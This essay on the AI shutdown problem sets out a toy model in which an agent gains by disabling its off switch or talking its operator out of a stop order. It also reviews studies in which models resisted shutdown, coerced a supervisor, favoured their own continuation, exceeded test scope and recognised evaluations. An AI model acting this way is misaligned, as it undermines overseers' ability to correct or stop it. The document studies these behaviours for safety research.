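Suppose the agent earns 1 point for each task, has time for 10 tasks, and knows that its operator will switch it off after 5. If it leaves the switch alone, it earns 5 points. If it disables the switch, which takes as long as one task, it earns 9. An agent that only maximizes its points will therefore disable the switch, even without a drive to survive.

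It doesn't even need to be confident of success. If the attempt fails, the agent has wasted one of its first five slots and earns 4 points. With probability p of success, its expected score is

9p + 4(1 − p) = 4 + 5p

which is more than 5 whenever p is above 0.2. So an attempt is worthwhile if it has better than a one in five chance of working. On the other hand, if the operator plans to switch the agent off after the tenth task, it has nothing to gain by resisting. An agent with a survival drive would still have a reason to resist then, and that is the practical difference between the two.

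This answers the claim that only a history of selection could make a machine resist shutdown, but it assumes that the agent cares about points it would earn after the shutdown, understands that the shutdown is coming, has some way to stop it, and pursues its goal consistently enough to act on all this. A chess program meets none of these conditions. As Boudry notes, no chess engine resists being turned off just before it delivers mate, because its goal doesn't extend beyond the game, or even the move.

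Omohundro expected more advanced systems to develop consistent preferences because inconsistent ones waste resources. A person who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever, wasting time and fuel. He thought a machine able to inspect and rewrite itself would remove such flaws until it behaved like a rational economic agent. This prediction about self-improving machines doesn't establish that a system trained by ordinary methods will have one consistent long-term goal.

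The argument also supports weaker conclusions about particular goals than its simplest versions suggest. Omohundro allowed exceptions for "perverse" goals, such as turning oneself off. Bostrom observed that software which can copy itself may not care what happens to any particular copy, as long as something keeps pursuing its goal. *Instrumental Divergence*, by the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, uses decision theory to examine what instrumental rationality favours when an agent's desires are chosen at random. Gallow found several biases, including towards choices that leave less to chance and towards keeping one's present desires. But a bias across all possible desires is weaker than a prediction about a given machine, because its developers did not choose its training at random.

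### Changing what the agent is paid for

Boudry's main reply is that designers can make goals conditional. An AI system should pursue its task only while it is running, and always subject to further instructions. He suggests adding a clause that sets the system's reward to zero if it resists shutdown or reprogramming. The table shows how such changes affect the agent with ten tasks, which again earns 1 point per task and expects an order to stop after the fifth.

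| Reward rule | Points if it accepts shutdown | Points if it disables the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Every completed task counts | 5 | 9 |
| Tasks done after the order to stop earn nothing | 5 | 4 |
| Any resistance sets the total to zero | 5 | 0 |
| The agent receives 5 extra points when it is shut down | 10 | 9 |

Under each of the last three rules, the agent does better to leave the switch alone. Nobody has made it less intelligent or given it any feelings about its survival. Valiant's conclusion can therefore be true of a capable agent with the right goal.

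However, if only the order to stop ends the scoring, the agent can gain by making sure that the order never comes. If it gives up one task to talk its operator out of giving the order, it earns 9 points without touching the switch. A rule that always counts only the first five tasks would remove this incentive, but the agent would then have no reason to continue if the operator wanted all ten.

The penalty for resisting works only if someone notices. If the operator detects tampering with probability d, disabling the switch earns 9(1 − d) points on average, which is more than 5 when d is below 4/9 (about 44 percent). Compensation must also be accurate, because an agent that receives 7 extra points for a shutdown that loses it only 5 will try to get itself switched off. Omohundro warned of this sort of problem in 2016, writing that simple proposals tend to create complex incentives, which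 bring back the same behaviour in a more complicated form. He also wrote that he had seen no evidence that designing safe goals was extremely hard.

The table assumes that the agent's goal exactly matches its reward rule, which may not be true of a machine that learns. The developer writes the rule, but the machine's behaviour comes from what it learned under that rule, and several different goals can produce the same scores in training. An agent that never had a chance to disable its switch would score equally well whether it had learned to obey orders to stop or just to finish as many tasks as possible. Bostrom claimed that any goal can go with any level of intelligence, but he similarly cautioned that this doesn't mean it would be easy in practice to give a machine a chosen goal.

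Valiant and Omohundro agree that a machine could either accept or resist shutdown, but they disagree about which to expect if people do nothing special. Valiant expects machines to accept shutdown unless someone gives them a reason to resist, while Omohundro expects capable machines to resist unless someone removes the reason. Valiant's expectation is sound for a system with a narrow, short-term goal, such as a junk-mail filter, but it holds for machines given longer and more open-ended work only if developers keep their goals limited. Omohundro's holds only if training produces agents that care about outcomes beyond their own shutdown and can plan for them. Neither argument establishes which of these conditions a given AI system meets, though experimenters can test directly whether it resists shutdown.

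## What AI systems do when faced with shutdown, and how well they are understood

Valiant predicts that robots will not resist being switched off unless people give them a history like that of living things. Experimenters can check this prediction, and language models are a fair test of it because nobody has bred them for survival. Since 2025, several groups have run shutdown tests of whether an AI system resists being switched off during a task. The results vary widely with the model and what the experimenters tell it.

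### Shutdown during a maths test

Palisade Research, an organisation that studies risks from AI, published the best-known test in 2025. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad called it the most comprehensive assessment then available. Palisade gave thirteen models a series of maths problems, and each model had to run a command to get the next problem. Partway through, the model received a notice that running the command again would shut it down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88 to 95 percent of runs.

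An explicit instruction to allow shutdown cut the rate of resistance to 2 percent for o3 and to zero for GPT-5, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72 percent of runs. Telling Grok 4 to accept shutdown even if it interrupted the task lowered its rate only to 67 percent. Telling it that shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction" lowered the rate to 2 percent.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team then built a similar test with a stricter measure, counting a run as compliant only if the model immediately requested the next problem. Without advance warning of a shutdown, Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in only 7 percent of 1,000 runs. When the instructions warned that a shutdown message might come and told the model to comply, the figure rose to 84 percent. It reached 100 percent when the instructions also made clear that shutdown took priority over the maths and explained how to comply.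 It stayed at 100 percent when the team added that it would wipe the model and replace it with a newer one. With those two sets of instructions, o3 and o4-mini also complied in all of their 500 runs.

Thorstad warns against treating Palisade's results as evidence that future systems would resist shutdown in a catastrophe. Nothing harmful was at stake in the maths test, it was one study of one task, and one model accounted for most of the resistance. He also thinks DeepMind's results show that clear requests, with reasons, do much to reduce resistance. These are good reasons to be cautious about predicting catastrophe, but the results still count against Valiant's prediction. His prediction did not depend on carefully worded instructions, and three models resisted shutdown although nobody had given them an evolutionary history.

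### Stop requests during programming work

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test that covers newer models and more ordinary work. The researchers took recordings of AI agents partway through programming jobs, inserted a request to stop, and noted how a model responded. The jobs came from two standard benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and from SWE-chat, a collection of real sessions between software developers and AI agents. The test used 50 jobs from each source, six wordings of the request and ten points at which to insert it, so each of the seven models faced 9,000 trials, for a total of 63,000.

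The model could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its operator. The researchers counted a model as non-compliant if it refused, postponed the shutdown or kept working. They also ran the two benchmarks without the signature check, using 300 trials per model on each. The table gives the percentage of trials in which each model did not comply.

| Model | SWE-bench, with check | SWE-bench, no check | Terminal-Bench, with check | Terminal-Bench, no check | SWE-chat, with check |
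|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9 | 8.7 | 11.7 | 47.5 | 6.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 16.0 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 1.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3 | 11.0 | 3.9 | 29.1 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6 | 6.7 | 1.1 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 7.3 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3.7 | 0 |
| Fable 5 | 0.1 | 3.7 | 0 | 23.0 | 0 |

The high rates without a signature check partly reflect reasonable caution, because an agent that obeys any text telling it to stop is easy to sabotage. The researchers showed this by hiding fake stop requests in files the models read. Gemini stopped for 26 of 32 fake requests, Grok for 15, Fable 5 for one and Qwen for none.

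The newer test and Palisade's measured different behavior, so these figures don't show that resistance has fallen from around 90 percent to almost nothing. Palisade's models had a chance to interfere with the shutdown itself, whereas these models only responded to a request, and on the two benchmarks the researchers blocked any commands the models issued. The newer test would also score an agent as fully compliant if it stopped its operator from ever making the request.

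### Why some models carry on

Ambiguous instructions explain much of the resistance to shutdown. The models Palisade tested had two conflicting orders, and most complied once they were told clearly which order took priority. Gemini 2.5 Pro also seems to have been confused about what the test was. In a third of its failures when it had no advance warning of the shutdown, its written reasoning included the question of whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge.

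But ambiguity can't easily explain why Grok 4 resisted in 67 percent of runs after an instruction that dealt with the conflict directly. It also doesn't explain why models sometimes checked the signature, received confirmation and carried on. These cases made up 61 percent of the non-compliant responses on SWE-chat. Some were probably slips, since the model agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone in almost a fifth of the non-compliant responses on SWE-chat.

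A learned habit of finishing tasks fits more of the evidence. Of the six stop requests, models were most likely to comply with the one that said the requesting team had cancelled the task. On SWE-chat, they failed to comply with it 0.3 percent of the time, compared with 2.7 percent for a plain request to stop now. Neither message mentions shutting down the model, so a survival drive doesn't obviously explain the difference. A habit of finishing tasks could explain it, because a cancelled task no longer needs to be finished.

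The models' own explanations support this. When a message told Kimi K3 to stop because it had used 95 percent of its budget, it wrote that it needed "to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". Biyani and colleagues found that models explicitly put the task first in 12 to 26 percent of non-compliant responses, depending on the source of the jobs. On SWE-bench, claims to be nearly finished became more common towards the end of a job. These explanations may not describe the real causes, and in about half of the non-compliant SWE-bench responses the models gave no explanation.

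The DeepMind team's control experiment is the best evidence against a survival drive in the maths test. When the team asked the models to shut down after finishing the maths, all three complied every time. A model that valued its own survival would have had just as much reason to resist then. The result doesn't rule out a mild preference for survival that instructions can override. Palisade's researchers also attribute the resistance largely to something like a drive to complete tasks, and say they never claimed that the models had a general will to survive.

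This is instrumental self-preservation, the possibility that Valiant's argument left out. Reinforcement learning probably encourages it, because developers reward agents for completing tasks. A similar tendency appears outside shutdown tests. After Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security testing, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) partly attributed this to a "willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task".

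Two other findings are harder to attribute to unfinished work. In a 2025 Anthropic experiment, which Thorstad also describes, Claude 4 read fictional emails implying that a supervisor was about to shut it down, and it tried to coerce the supervisor into cancelling the shutdown. In another version, the researchers gave the models no particular goal and told them that their replacement would have the same priorities. Most models still tried to prevent the replacement. Some wrote that self-preservation was critical, while others reasoned that shutting them down must be bad for the company. Anthropic suspected that the behaviour came from a mixture of a desire to survive, faulty reasoning and distrust of the set-up.

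The second finding comes from *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), in which Migliarini and colleagues asked models to decide whether one AI system should replace another. A consistent model would give the same answer whichever of the two systems it was, but most favoured themselves, especially when the rival was only slightly better. A capable model can largely lack this bias, since one of Anthropic's Sonnet models favoured itself only 3.5 percent of the time and scored 83 percent on a test of difficult science questions.

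A milder case comes from everyday work at OpenAI. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *得知将被关停后，OpenAI内部模型曾考虑实现自我重启* (2026) that a model working as a researcher's assistant read in a chat that a system update would shut down its instance. It considered arranging its own restart, but instead saved notes for a handover and warned the researcher about the interruption. Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, did not regard this as misalignment, but said that a model's preparations for shutdown could make other incidents worse. The model might have been protecting itself or its work, and its behaviour doesn't show which.

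### What human writing may pass on

Models may resist replacement because they imitate what people under threat say and do in the text they learned from. If so, they have acquired, through human writing, part of the evolved heritage that Valiant thought machines would lack.

Research at the University of California offers some support for this. Fortune (2026) reported that models in the study acted to protect other models from shutdown, which a drive for self-preservation doesn't explain. The researchers suggested that the models may have learned this behaviour from human data, since people try to protect loved ones and even strangers they empathise with. They also considered a general aversion to harming other agents. Both explanations are guesses, and both could be true, because a model could have learned the aversion from human writing too.

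Human writing can't fully explain this behavior. All large language models learn from huge collections of it, yet on Terminal-Bench with the signature check, Qwen failed to comply in 11.7 percent of trials and Fable 5 in none. Later training presumably explains much of the difference. None of these studies ran a direct test, which would train two otherwise identical models, one of them on text without examples of self-preservation, and then try to shut both down.

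### Protecting a goal

A model might also try to preserve its goals without caring about its own existence. Højmark and Newman (2026), of the safety organisation Apollo Research, describe reasoning of this kind in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*. In transcripts of standard tests, the model GLM-5.3 occasionally considered how training on its current actions might shape future models. For example, it reasoned that if it misbehaved now, training might make the misbehaviour more likely later. Nobody had prompted it to think about this, and the tests did not mention training.

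GLM-5.3 seemed to believe that the goals it was protecting were the ones its developers wanted, so in that sense it was trying to remain well behaved. But a model with a bad goal could use the same reasoning to hide that goal during training, a possibility that Boudry and Friederich set aside. Højmark and Newman did not observe GLM-5.3 doing this, but they did find one of the abilities it would require. Their best guess is that the reasoning came from reinforcement learning, as the model learned to think about what would earn a reward.

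### From explosives to drug trials

In later interviews, Valiant gave a different reason for calm, which does not depend on machines' goals. He told Quanta Magazine in 2016 that people would understand machine intelligence as they understand the physics of explosives, and could predict its behaviour well enough to generally avoid unintended damage. He granted that a system that learns from its environment might cause unforeseeable harm in some environments, but he did not think AI was fundamentally different from other powerful technologies.

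He told Carroll something similar in 2024. He said fears of a runaway superintelligence usually rest on "some sort of mysticism", in which machines become intelligent in a way that people don't understand. He expected machines to improve in ways people do understand, such as learning and reasoning. AI would then be like chemistry, a science in which bad things can happen but people have some control over what goes wrong. He also compared it to the pharmaceutical industry, where companies test new drugs thoroughly because nobody can predict whether they will work, though the tests may miss something. He called it "a misplaced fear" that machines would take over without people letting them.

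Valiant's two comparisons, to explosives and to drug trials, differ in how much theory can predict. Explosives are largely what he calls theoryful, because an engineer can calculate a blast before setting it off. People rely on drug trials when theory can't predict the result. By 2024, then, part of his reassurance rested on testing and caution, which can work without a full understanding but can also fail without warning.

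Developers understand the learning process in the sense Valiant meant, but that understanding doesn't let them predict what a particular trained model will do, just as it doesn't give a bank's engineers a theory of fraud. Biyani and colleagues had to run trials to find that Qwen failed to comply with 0.9 percent of stop requests on one benchmark and 11.7 percent on another, because nobody could have calculated those rates from its training method.

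Interpretability researchers try to close this gap by working out what happens inside a trained network. A DeepMind team that specialises in this ran the shutdown study, but it relied on changing the instructions and reading the model's written reasoning. These methods convincingly explained one behaviour in one test, but they are closer to how a psychologist studies a person than to how an engineer calculates a blast.

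### How far tests can predict behaviour

Events in 2026 supported the concession Valiant made in 2016. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website or worked around a restriction to reach data. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it found had minimal impact.

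A more serious incident happened when the UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5 on a cybersecurity exercise with internet access and without Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. That failure rate, about a fifth, is useful, but an operator can't use it to predict whether the next run will go wrong. Valiant drew the same lesson from PAC learning when he told Carroll that people should be very careful about using AI where safety is critical.

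The comparison with drugs fits some of what developers now do, and OpenAI has taken the kind of precautions Valiant expected. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an OpenAI model for long tasks that failed during internal use in ways earlier tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and added monitoring before restoring limited access. Regulators similarly withdraw a drug when patients suffer side effects that the trials missed. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, by August the company had also paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run until smaller ones gave more evidence of safety.

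A model can sometimes recognise a test and may then behave differently, whereas a drug acts the same way whether or not the patient is in a trial. According to OpenAI's alignment research blog, some alignment test results have already been influenced by models' awareness that they were being evaluated. A good result may therefore be weak evidence of how a model will behave in use, because the PAC guarantee covers only cases like those in the test.

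More realistic tests can reduce this problem. Biyani and colleagues asked two other AI models to estimate the probability that each transcript came from an evaluation. With the stop request included, the estimates averaged about 0.95 or higher for the benchmark transcripts and 0.79 for the SWE-chat transcripts. They averaged 0.81 for transcripts of real use, so the two models rated the SWE-chat tests no more likely to be evaluations than real use. This doesn't establish what the tested models themselves suspected.

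Even a realistic test has statistical limits. Four of the seven models had no non-compliant responses in 3,000 trials each on SWE-chat. If a model's true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. With 3,000 trials, that chance is 5 percent when p is about 0.1 percent, so a higher rate is unlikely. But the trials came from only 50 recorded sessions. In the extreme case where all trials from a session have the same result, only 50 are independent, and a rate of almost 6 percent would be plausible. Even a rate of 0.1 percent would mean about 1,000 failures in a million requests.

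None of these incidents came close to a takeover, and people had made all the cybersecurity incidents possible by giving the models internet access. The UK institute did so deliberately, but in three earlier incidents, Anthropic's models got online because someone had misconfigured a test environment. Valiant may be right that machines will not take over unless people let them, but people can do that by mistake.
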